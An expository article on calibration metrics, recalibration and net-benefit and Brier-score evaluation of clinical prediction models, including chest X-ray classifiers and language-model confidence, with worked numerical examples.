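The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of positives divided by the sum of the predicted risks. That sum is the number of positives expected if the risks are right. If a model's risks for the 10,000 X-rays add up to 400 and 200 X-rays have the finding, the ratio is 0.5 and the risks are on average twice as high as they should be. A ratio above 1 means that the risks are on average too low. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than expected.

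The calibration intercept measures the same thing in log-odds. Adding it to every patient's predicted log-odds makes the average predicted risk match the prevalence. The target is 0, and a negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.2. Its ratio was only 1.23 because multiplying the odds changes the risk by a smaller factor when the outcome is common. When nearly all risks are low, the intercept is close to the natural log of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an intercept of about −0.7.

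The calibration slope is the b in a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted risk x:

log-odds of the finding = a + b × log-odds of x

(The a here is not the calibration intercept, which is estimated with b fixed at 1.) The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. If a model has a slope of 0.5 and its predictions of 2% are correct, a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 8.6%, and a predicted risk of 0.1% to a true risk of about 0.45%. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together. ADNEX's risks were too low, but its slope of 0.93 meant that they had about the right spread. A model for coronary artery disease did worse on both counts when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept of −1.04 meant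 that its risks were too high on average, and its slope of 0.63 meant that they were too extreme.

A calibration slope of 1 doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) warn that a model can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 while its calibration curve is far from the diagonal. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, looked at 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

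A calibration plot has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis, so a moderately calibrated model follows the diagonal. The plot can show that a model overestimates some risks and underestimates others, which a single number may hide. Some papers report the Hosmer-Lemeshow test instead. Van Calster and colleagues consider it outdated because its p-value doesn't show the direction or size of the miscalibration.

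Strong calibration is unattainable in practice. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) wrote in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models* that it occurs "only in utopia", and nobody could check it for an X-ray program, because no two images are the same. Calibration plots for subgroups offer a partial check. Suppose half of the 10,000 patients are outpatients with a true risk of 0.5% and half are inpatients with a true risk of 3.5%. A model that gives everyone 2% is moderately calibrated, because 2% of the patients with that prediction have the finding. But it overstates the risk of outpatients fourfold, understates that of inpatients, and cannot tell patients apart. Separate plots for the two groups would show the error.

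### Expected calibration error and its bins

Machine learning papers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the cases into bins by predicted risk and averages the gap between the predicted and observed rates:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |o_b − x_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, o_b is the share of them that are positive, and x_b is their average predicted risk. The standard version uses bins of equal width (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). With 15 bins, the first covers predicted risks from 0 to 6.7%, which may include nearly every case when the finding is rare.

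Suppose a model swaps the risks of the same two halves, predicting 3.5% for the patients whose true risk is 0.5% and 0.5% for those whose true risk is 3.5%. The table assumes that the finding occurs at exactly the true rate in each half.

| Measure | True risks | Swapped risks | 2% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | −1 | undefined |
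| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, one bin per predicted risk | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.0194 | 0.0203 | 0.0196 |

Every prediction of the swapped model is off by three percentage points, and the patients it ranks as lower risk are seven times as likely to have the finding. With 15 equal-width bins, all 10,000 cases fall into the first bin, where the average prediction and the observed rate are both 2%, so the measured calibration error is zero. Splitting the cases by predicted risk into two groups of 5,000 gives the correct error of 0.03. Equal-width binning would need at least 29 bins to give the same result.

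When one bin holds everyone, ECE equals the absolute difference between the average predicted risk and the prevalence, and any other binning gives an ECE at least that large. For a rare finding, equal-width bins can put nearly everyone in the lowest bin, so ECE may add almost nothing to the observed-to-expected ratio. ECE is also small for any model whose predictions stay low. A model that gave all 10,000 patients a risk of 0% would have an ECE of 0.02, which many papers would present as good calibration.

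Papers also use ECE for two different quantities. One version compares the predicted risk with the rate of the finding, as in the formula above. The other compares the probability the model gives to the more likely answer with the share of correct answers. As *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, this probability is never below 50% when there are two possible answers, so half the bins stay empty. For a rare finding, this version mostly measures whether the model's high probabilities that patients don't have it are accurate.

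The integrated calibration index (ICI) does without bins. It first fits a smooth curve ô(x), the estimated rate of the finding at each predicted risk x, and then averages the distance from the diagonal over the patients:

ICI = (1/n) Σ |ô(xᵢ) − xᵢ|

For the swapped model, the index is 0.03 if the curve passes through both groups. The result depends on the smoothing method, and a curve that is too stiff could miss a local problem, as a wide bin does. Like ECE, the index averages absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether the risks are too high or too low.

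### Errors that come from chance

Using more bins makes ECE more sensitive but also noisier. Suppose every patient has a true risk very close to 2% and a model predicts each risk correctly, so its true calibration error is zero. Sorting 10,000 X-rays into ten equal groups by predicted risk would still give an ECE of about 0.0035, because of chance differences between the groups. The ECE would be about 0.011 with 1,000 X-rays and about 0.015 with 500, which is not far below the 0.02 for a model that predicts zero risk for everyone.

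ECE's bias is always upward, because it uses the absolute gaps between predicted and observed rates, so gaps due to chance can't cancel out. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) also describes ECE as biased and strongly dependent on the number of bins. According to *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), a perfectly calibrated model can have a higher calibration error than a mediocre one when the dataset is small. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) deals with this by reporting the Brier score alongside ECE and relying on the Brier score when the two disagree. The Brier score doesn't require binning, but the less calibrated of two models may have the better Brier score.

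In a 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues repeat a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 200 patients with the event takes about 10,000 X-rays. They add that researchers still need to study how prevalence affects the requirement. With fewer patients, they consider it acceptable to report only the calibration intercept and slope.

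### Drawing a plot that shows the low risks

On a standard calibration plot 10 centimetres wide, with axes from 0 to 100%, the patients at 0.5% and those at 3.5% are 3 millimetres apart, so even the swapped model would look close to the diagonal. The simplest remedy is a second panel running only from 0 to 10%, or to a little above the highest threshold a doctor might use. A logarithmic scale on both axes also works, and makes a twofold error look equally large at 0.5% and at 20%. It can't show an observed rate of zero, so a group without positives needs a mark at the bottom edge and another at the upper end of its confidence interval.

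The groups should contain equal numbers of patients rather than cover equal ranges of risk. Ten groups of 1,000 X-rays would have 20 positives each on average, but the lowest groups might have only two. Two positives in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%, so the plot needs confidence intervals. Histograms along the bottom, one for positives and one for negatives, show how many patients have each predicted risk.

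A smoothed curve avoids having to choose groups. Researchers commonly use loess, which fits a small regression around each point, or splines, which join short curves. Isotonic regression needs no smoothing setting. It sorts patients by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-risk group has the higher observed rate, which produces a staircase that never falls as predicted risk rises. This method assumes that a higher score never means a lower risk, so for the swapped model it would merge both halves into one step at 2%, and the curve would not show the reversed ranking. All these curves are unreliable at high predicted risks if only a few dozen patients have predictions that high.

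### What recalibration can repair

If a model's predicted risks are wrong in a consistent way, a hospital can correct them without retraining the model. The hospital uses cases with known outcomes to fit a function that converts the original risks into adjusted ones, then tests the function on other cases.

Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration, uses the slope formula from above. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, write it as

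log-odds of the new risk = a + b × log-odds of the old risk

In Platt scaling, a moves all the risks up or down and b changes their spread. Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, the temperature. It divides the log-odds by this number, which moves all risks towards or away from 50%. It therefore works poorly for a rare finding if the main problem is that the predicted risks are too high. Suppose a model doubles everyone's odds, so that it predicts 2% for a patient whose true risk is 1% and 46% for a patient whose true risk is 30%. Platt scaling corrects both predictions by subtracting 0.69 from the log-odds. Temperature scaling would need a temperature of about 0.85 for the first patient and 0.18 for the second, so no single temperature corrects both.

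Isotonic regression can also recalibrate a model, using the height of each step as the new risk. It can correct a curve of any rising shape, but it needs more data. When a finding is rare, the lowest step may contain no positives, which gives everyone on it a risk of exactly zero. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses this method to recalibrate scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), fitting the regression on 12,322 chest X-rays, of which 3.97% were positive. It limits the new risks to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

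Recalibrating a model with a strictly increasing function doesn't make it better at telling patients apart. The function keeps all patients in the same order, so AUROC and average precision don't change. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) applied temperature scaling to a model that predicts 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. AUROC stayed at 0.739, while ECE fell from 2.08% to 1.97%, well within the variation between their training runs.

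Isotonic regression gives patients on the same step the same risk, so it isn't strictly increasing, and these ties can slightly lower AUROC on new patients. Platt scaling can change the ranking only if the slope b is zero or negative. On the swapped model, the fitted slope would be −1, which would reverse the ranking and restore every true risk. A real model with a negative slope probably has its labels reversed.

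Recalibration on the whole population also leaves errors in subgroups. If a model gives both outpatients and inpatients a 2% risk, recalibrating that number will still give both groups the same risk, even if their actual risks differ. Xu and colleagues, who predicted deaths in intensive care, recalibrated their models separately in each of 17 diagnosis groups, where mortality ranged from 1.7% to 22%. Separate recalibration leaves less data for each fit. The group with the lowest mortality, heart bypass patients, included only 43 deaths.

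### Calibration of medical image models

The training method can affect calibration far more than ranking. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, trained six models to detect 14 findings and tested them on 25,596 chest X-rays from 2,797 patients. Five of the models had first learned from everyday photographs, and the sixth, EVA-X-S, from a large collection of unlabelled chest X-rays. Seelaboyina and Khan trained each model in two ways, one that gave extra weight to errors on positives in proportion to their rarity and one that treated all errors alike.

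| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, extra weight on positives | 0.808 | 0.390 |
| DenseNet121, equal weights | 0.805 | 0.014 |
| EVA-X-S, extra weight on positives | 0.798 | 0.378 |
| EVA-X-S, equal weights | 0.828 | 0.012 |

An ECE of 0.39 is enormous for findings with an average prevalence of about 8%. It is also what one would expect, because weighting the positives multiplies the best prediction's odds, as it did for the reweighted Brier score. Platt scaling removed most of the error. The average of the five photograph-trained models had an ECE of 0.397, which fell to 0.013 when Seelaboyina and Khan recalibrated each model before averaging. AUROC hardly moved, from 0.814 to 0.813. (It could move at all only because they combined the models after recalibrating them.)

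The large errors in this study are real, because with so many images, chance couldn't raise ECE that far above the average gap between predicted and true risk. The small errors are harder to interpret. Seelaboyina and Khan used 15 bins, and the models trained with equal weights had a median predicted risk of about 1%. If the bins had equal widths, more than half of the predictions would be in the first. Hernia, the rarest finding, appeared on 86 images (0.3%), so a model that predicted zero risk for every image would have had an ECE of only 0.003 for hernia.

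Lechuga López and colleagues also worried that a low overall ECE hides problems with rare conditions, but they used a misleading measure to show this. They calculated ECE separately among patients who had each condition, and interpreted the average of 49%, for a model with an overall ECE of 2.08%, as severe miscalibration. However, the observed rate among patients who have a condition is always 100%, so even correct risks look far too low, as with the Brier score among positives. For upper respiratory disease, their ECEs of 92% among positives and 5.5% among negatives imply average predicted risks of about 8% and 5.5%. The model therefore barely separates the two groups, but its overall ECE of 0.68% is not evidence that its risks are wrong.

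Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can classify X-rays without training on labelled examples. Their confidence can be too high or too low. In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), BioMedCLIP classified 50% of the images in one chest X-ray dataset correctly, but its average confidence was 79%. On another dataset, MedCLIP was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of 50%.

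Correcting such a model at one hospital may not help at another. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,638 experiments with eight models on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They ranked seven calibration approaches by ECE on one dataset, then on another of the same kind. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.06 over 30 comparisons. Each comparison is weak evidence because it ranks only seven approaches, but the average suggests that a hospital should check calibration on its own patients.

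### Stated confidence as a predicted risk

General language models can give a confidence in words or numbers when prompted, but confidence in an answer is different from the risk of the finding. Suppose a language model flagged the same X-rays as setting A, out of the 10,000, and gave 90% confidence for every answer. It would be right on 9,000 X-rays, so its confidence in its answers would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If those confidences were used to calculate predicted risks, each flagged X-ray would have a risk of 90% and each of the others 10%. Those risks add up to 1,928 expected positives, when there are actually 200, and their ECE is 0.17.

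*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline in pediatric wrist fracture detection* (2026) tested this conversion on 2,298 image-level predictions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a yes or no and a confidence from 0 to 100. The resulting scores had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than chance, so recalibration could not have made them useful. Gemini stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. These models are about two years old, and newer ones may do better, but calibration still seems to vary from model to model. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark of Oral Autoimmune Blistering Diseases* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had similar Brier scores for their chosen answers (0.104 and 0.109) but calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.08.

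Developers can also use the probability that a language model assigns to the words of its answer. On 2,487 US medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that these probabilities had better Brier scores than the confidence the models stated, though the difference was small for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, used them as predicted risks for sepsis deaths, the spread of gastric cancer and a type of leukaemia. They gave GPT-4o and a Llama model 10 to 50 earlier patients as examples and tested them on 400 others. The raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1 and had very poor Brier scores. Recalibration brought the scores level with those of the best conventional models. However, Platt scaling narrowed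 the range of predicted risks and, on two of the three datasets, led to worse decisions at the clinical thresholds than the raw probabilities did. This may be due more to the small number of patients used to fit it than to the method itself.

Training can directly improve a model's stated confidence. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, fine-tuned two open models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, partly with a Brier-style penalty on their stated confidence. This cut calibration error by at least 60% on three medical-image question sets.

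The most encouraging result comes from *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026), in which a language model gave a numerical estimate of each patient's risk of losing blood supply to part of the brain after a haemorrhage. At three stages of care, its calibration slopes were between 0.81 and 0.97 and its intercepts between −0.04 and −0.35, close to the targets of 1 and 0. The confidence intervals were wide, running from 0.44 to 1.18 for the slope at the first stage. The reported predictive values also imply that about 30% of the patients had the complication, so the study gives little indication of whether a language model can distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 3.5%.

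## Net benefit and Brier scores limited to clinical thresholds

A hospital with well-calibrated risks still has to decide whether acting on them would do more good than harm. That depends on the exchange rate, which is the number of false positives clinicians would accept to gain one true positive. With net benefit, clinicians set that rate themselves, whereas in most of the measures so far it is fixed by the formula.

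### From the exchange rate to net benefit

At a decision threshold t, the exchange rate is (1 − t) / t, so one false positive does t / (1 − t) as much harm as one true positive does good. At a 5% threshold, that fraction is 1/19. If each true positive counts as 1, the average over all n patients is

Net benefit = TP/n − [t / (1 − t)] × FP/n

| Decision threshold | False positives accepted per true positive | Setting A | Setting B | Flag everyone |
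|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0170 | 0.0119 | 0.0101 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0128 | 0.0115 | −0.0316 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0071 | 0.0109 | −0.0889 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.0065 | 0.0096 | −0.2250 |

Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so A's 0.0170 at a 1% threshold is equivalent to finding 170 positives among the 10,000 X-rays with no false positives. At a 20% threshold, A still finds 180 true positives, but its 980 false positives cancel out 245, so a hospital with that threshold would do better without A.

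Net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence, so it is always small for a rare finding. Some researchers divide net benefit by the prevalence to express it as a percentage of the maximum, which is 85% for A (0.0170) and 60% for B (0.0119).

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through a closer case. Of 100 men with a raised level of PSA, a blood protein linked to prostate cancer, 25 have a high-grade tumour. Doctors can biopsy all of them, or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker, 22 of whom have such a tumour. Using the marker spares 25 men a needless biopsy but misses three cancers. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. Net benefit is then 0.25 − 0.75/9 = 0.167 for biopsying everyone and 0.22 − 0.50/9 = 0.164 for using the marker, so using the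 marker is slightly worse. It becomes the better option above a threshold of about 11%, because 3 of the 28 men who test negative have high-grade cancer. The marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% are not enough on their own to work this out.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit against the decision threshold, with a line for each model or test and for the strategies of treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, advise readers to settle on a reasonable range of thresholds first and then see which line is highest within it. The threshold depends on the harms of false positives and false negatives, which the curve does not show. Some papers nevertheless choose the threshold from the curve. For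 example, they might find that a model does best between 30% and 40% and recommend treating patients above that risk.

If a hospital sees only the flags from A or B, the highest line on the plot changes three times:

- Below a threshold of 0.23%, flagging everyone is best.
- From 0.23% to 6.4%, A is best.
- From 6.4% to 55%, B is best.
- Above 55%, flagging nobody is best.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* explains such patterns through the positive predictive value. The formula for net benefit can be rewritten as

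Net benefit = share of cases flagged × (positive predictive value − t) / (1 − t)

so *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) can state the rule simply: a test beats treating no one when its positive predictive value is above the threshold.

A classifier beats treating everyone when the rate of the finding among unflagged patients is below the threshold. Classifier A is therefore worth using at thresholds between 0.23% and 15.5%, and classifier B at thresholds between 0.82% and 55%.

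At the crossing point of 6.4%, where one true positive is worth 14.7 false positives, A and B have the same net benefit (0.0113). But A flags 1,160 patients and B flags 218, so a paper should report the counts as well.

If the hospital also sees the scores, the flags change with the threshold. The three-score classifier, with its calibrated risks of 55%, 6.4% and 0.23%, switches strategies exactly where the lines cross, so its curve is the highest at every threshold. If it reported half of each true risk, it would stop flagging the middle group at a threshold of 3.2%. At a threshold of 5%, it would then have B's net benefit of 0.0115 instead of A's 0.0128. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests plotting the best achievable curve next to the actual one, to show how much recalibration could improve net benefit. With few positives,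 the best curve will look better than it should, because the cutoffs are chosen and tested on the same patients.

Using a miscalibrated model can be worse than using no model. The Framingham heart-disease model overestimates risk in the United Kingdom, and at one widely used threshold its net benefit was zero or less.

When the usual practice is to treat everyone, counting the treatments avoided is more natural. At a 1% threshold, A leaves 8,820 healthy patients unflagged and misses 20 positives, each of which counts as much as 99 false positives. This is equivalent to sparing 6,840 of the 10,000 patients an unnecessary follow-up without missing any positives.

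Vickers and colleagues see little need for significance tests when choosing between strategies. Someone hurrying home should take the bus that averages 30 minutes over the one that averages 35, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. That is sensible when one has to choose now, but with a rare finding the ranking may be close to arbitrary. A test set of 500 X-rays has about ten positives, and detecting one more or one fewer changes net benefit by 0.002, which is more than the 0.0014 gap between A and B at a 5% threshold.

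### Where the Brier score picks the wrong test

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares the Brier score with net benefit in cases where the better choice seemed clear. In its main example, 20% of patients have a condition that is fatal if missed and easy to cure if found early. One test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. There are also two prediction models that both have an AUROC of 0.75, but one overestimates risk and the other underestimates it.

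| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.1386 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 |
| Specific test | 0.1169 | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 |
| Model that overestimates | 0.1708 | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Model that underestimates | 0.1540 | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |

(Their formula for net benefit uses the abbreviations TPR and FPR, which usually mean sensitivity and 1 − specificity. The numbers come out right only if they mean true and false positives as shares of all patients.)

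The specific test has the better Brier score, although it misses half of the patients with a fatal, curable condition. The gap is much wider if the flags are read as risks of 0 and 1, with scores of 0.14 for the specific test and 0.41 for the sensitive test. At a 5% threshold, the sensitive test has a much higher net benefit. Per 100 patients, it finds nine more positives than the specific test and produces 36 more false positives, so its net benefit is higher at any threshold below 20%.

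The two models differ from the true risks by the same amount in log-odds, but in opposite directions. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, one predicts 40% and the other 8%. The overestimate is further off in percentage points, so that model has the worse Brier score. But the underestimate is worse for a doctor who treats patients when their predicted risk is above 5%. The doctor would treat only patients whose true risk is above 12.5% with that model, and everyone above 1.9% with the other. At this threshold, failing to treat patients with a 10% risk does more harm than unnecessarily treating patients with a 3% risk.

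Assel and colleagues also compared default strategies, but less convincingly. Treating everyone gets a Brier score of 0.80, far worse than the 0.20 for treating no one, but only because they read "treat everyone" as a prediction that every patient has a 100% risk. A doctor who treats everyone at a 5% threshold may believe that each patient has a 20% risk, and that prediction scores 0.16.

They don't reject the Brier score altogether, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. They object to using it to decide which test belongs in the clinic, as in a fertility treatment study that chose models by Brier score and then recommended them for setting drug doses.

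### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The reply to Assel and colleagues starts from the expected cost of errors. Let a false positive cost c and a missed case cost 1 − c, where c is the decision threshold. These costs have the same ratio as in net benefit. The average cost per patient is

L(c) = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n

which equals (1 − c) × (prevalence − net benefit). At any one threshold, the model with the lowest cost therefore has the highest net benefit.

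Now let the threshold vary evenly from 0 to 1, and consider a patient with a predicted risk of x. If the patient doesn't have the finding, the prediction leads to a false positive at every threshold up to x. Adding up the cost c over those thresholds gives x²/2. If the patient does have the finding, the prediction leads to a miss at every threshold above x, and adding up 1 − c gives (1 − x)²/2. Both results are half the squared error, so

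average of L(c) over all thresholds = Brier score / 2

Flores and colleagues leave the one half out of their theorem, although the proof in their appendix ends with the missing factor of 2. *Weighted Brier Score* includes it. Millard and colleagues double both costs, so their average equals the full Brier score. The constant doesn't affect which model ranks first.

The specific test has the better Brier score because the score weights all thresholds equally, and this test is better at every threshold above 20%, which is four fifths of the range. Most of those thresholds make no sense for a fatal condition with a safe cure.

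The same thing happens with rare findings. Thresholds above 50%, at which a false alarm is worse than a miss, contribute 38% of the three-score classifier's Brier score, while thresholds below 10% contribute about 9%.

Log loss is also an average of L(c), but its weights of 1 / [c(1 − c)] are spread evenly on the log-odds scale, so the range from 1% to 10% gets slightly more weight than the range from 10% to 50%. This makes log loss more sensitive than the Brier score to the difference between risks of 0.1% and 2%.

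### Keeping only the plausible thresholds

Flores and colleagues conclude that the average should cover only thresholds that clinicians consider plausible, from a to b. The calculation is the same as before with new limits. First raise every predicted risk below a to a, and lower every one above b to b. If x* is the adjusted risk, a patient without the finding contributes (x*² − a²)/2, and a patient with it contributes [(1 − x*)² − (1 − b)²]/2. The average cost is therefore

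[mean of (y − x*)² − mean of (y − y*)²] / [2(b − a)]

where y is the outcome and y* is the outcome after the same adjustment, so 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b. The second mean is the same for every model on a given test set. The formula needs only two Brier scores, and with limits of 0 and 1 it gives half the ordinary one. The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores any error that leaves a risk on the same side of the range. With limits of 1% and 5%, predictions of 10% and 90% score the same.

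For a test that gives only a yes-or-no result, the loss changes linearly with the threshold, so the average loss over a range equals the loss at its midpoint, which is 12.5% for a range of 5% to 20%. The sensitive test's average loss is 0.059 and the specific test's is 0.093, the reverse of their order on the Brier score. Treating everyone has a higher net benefit than the specific test at 5%, but its average loss is slightly higher, at 0.100, because it does badly near the upper end of the range.

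On the X-rays, for thresholds from 1% to 5%, A is better, at 0.0049 against 0.0081 for B. From 10% to 20%, B is better, at 0.0083 against 0.0164 for A. Because the range determines which classifier is better, it needs the same clinical justification as a single threshold.

### The breast cancer example

Flores and colleagues tried this on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network. Doctors can offer tamoxifen, a preventive drug, to women at raised risk of breast cancer, but guidelines disagree about the risk threshold. Older standards used 1.66%, other sources cite 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regression models, one with breast density as a predictor and one without, and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained one XGBoost version with an internal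 decision threshold of 2%.

| | Logistic, without density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

The modified model has by far the worst Brier score and log loss over the full range of thresholds, but the best bounded score, which covers only the thresholds doctors would use. Choosing a model by the ordinary Brier score would therefore rule out the one that performs best at those thresholds.

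However, the other three models look like weak comparators. Their AUROCs are about 0.6, so they can barely beat the Brier score from predicting the prevalence for everyone. A Brier score of 0.0263 therefore implies a prevalence of at most about 2.7%. Predicting a 2.7% risk for every woman would give a log loss of about 0.124, better than any of the four models. All four must therefore be badly miscalibrated, and recalibration might have removed much of the difference between them. Offering tamoxifen to every woman would give a bounded score of about 0.00061, which is better than three of the models and fairly close to the fourth. Flores and colleagues give no error bars for these results. The example shows that the ranking can reverse, but it is weak evidence for the modified model.

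### Weighting the thresholds

A range with sharp limits gives full weight to a threshold of 2.9% and none to 3.1%. *Weighted Brier Score*, by Zhu, Zheng and Chan, uses a smooth curve of weights instead:

Weighted Brier score = ∫ L(c) w(c) dc

The weights w(c) describe how common each threshold is among patients, and they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues use beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A flat curve gives half the ordinary Brier score. Two of their other choices, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15), peak at a threshold of 12.5%, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false positive, but Beta(3, 15) is narrower.

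In one simulation, two perfectly calibrated models had the same AUROC (0.831) and the same Brier score. When the Brier score was weighted towards low thresholds, the first model scored 0.096 and the second scored a better 0.073, because it was better at separating low-risk patients. The second model also had a higher net benefit at a 30% threshold (0.384 versus 0.327). A third model used distorted versions of the second model's risks, but no patient crossed the 30% threshold, so its net benefit there was the same. Its weighted Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.076. Net benefit at one threshold can't detect such errors, but a weighted Brier score with some weight on every threshold can, because it is strictly proper.

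They also used records of 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 men under surveillance for prostate cancer to compare a well-calibrated model with one that ranked patients better. The first was trained on the real biopsy results. The second had an extra, simulated predictor but was trained on results with simulated errors, and it overestimated risk. The second model had the higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.76), and the two models' ordinary Brier scores were not clearly different. The well-calibrated model had the better Beta(2, 8) score (0.088 against 0.096) and the higher net benefit at a 12.5% threshold.

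Choosing the curve is difficult, especially at low thresholds. Beta(2, 20) peaks at 5%, where A has the higher net benefit, but the curve's long right tail brings its mean to 9.1%. For a test that gives only a flag, the weighted cost depends only on the mean, so B would have the lower cost. Flores and colleagues object to beta weights partly for this reason, and partly because few clinicians could say how widely the curve should spread. Upper and lower limits are easier to discuss.

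Another option is to average net benefit itself. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) summarizes a model by the area under its whole decision curve, from 0 to 100%. This gives very heavy weight to high thresholds, because the penalty for a false positive grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. At a threshold of 99%, one false positive cancels out 99 true positives. The area is finite only if all predicted risks stay below some fixed level under 100%. Millard and colleagues say that the area has no meaningful interpretation.

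### Who sets the threshold

The most common objection to net benefit is that the exchange rate is subjective. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a predicted risk without some idea of which risks are high. If a model predicts a 40% risk of cancer and no one knows whether that justifies a biopsy, the model is useless whatever its score.

They also think a reasonable range is easier to find than people expect. In their example, a urologist would personally do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, a threshold of 10%. The urologist rules out thresholds below 5% because 5% is about the prevalence among 70-year-olds and is close to the 4% risk of infection from the biopsy. Few patients with a risk above 20% would refuse a biopsy. The range of 5% to 20% allows for differences between doctors and between patients, so a study doesn't have to ask each patient for a threshold.

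The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Its benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks with the same side effects, the threshold would be 5%. A more effective drug can therefore change which classifier a hospital should use.

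A range of thresholds doesn't always show whether A or B is better. If radiologists' thresholds for the X-rays ran from 2% to 10%, A would be better for some radiologists and B for others. Vickers and colleagues would then call the benefit unproven, or limit the recommendation to particular preferences. A hospital with access to the scores could more simply let each radiologist apply a different threshold to the same calibrated risks.

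Net benefit also leaves out the burden of the test itself. To correct this, researchers can decide how many patients they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If they would scan at most 30 patients with MRI, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit. At a prevalence of 2%, even a perfect test has a net benefit of 0.02 before the subtraction, so scanning everyone could never be worthwhile. A program that reads X-rays the hospital has already taken adds much less burden.

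### Patients with different preferences

Each point on a decision curve assumes that all patients share one threshold. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, where a younger patient, who has more years to gain, might accept an operation at a 10% risk of progression and an older patient only at 20%. If both have a predicted risk of 15%, only the younger patient should have surgery. Neither the net benefit at 10% nor the one at 20% describes a population that includes both patients.

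One could calculate net benefit separately for each group and add the results, but a true positive would then count as 1 in both groups, even though finding a cancer early is worth more to the younger patients. Millard and colleagues point out that true positives are worth the same in both groups only in special cases. In their example of two osteoporosis drugs, the stronger drug's higher cost would have to exactly offset its extra benefit.

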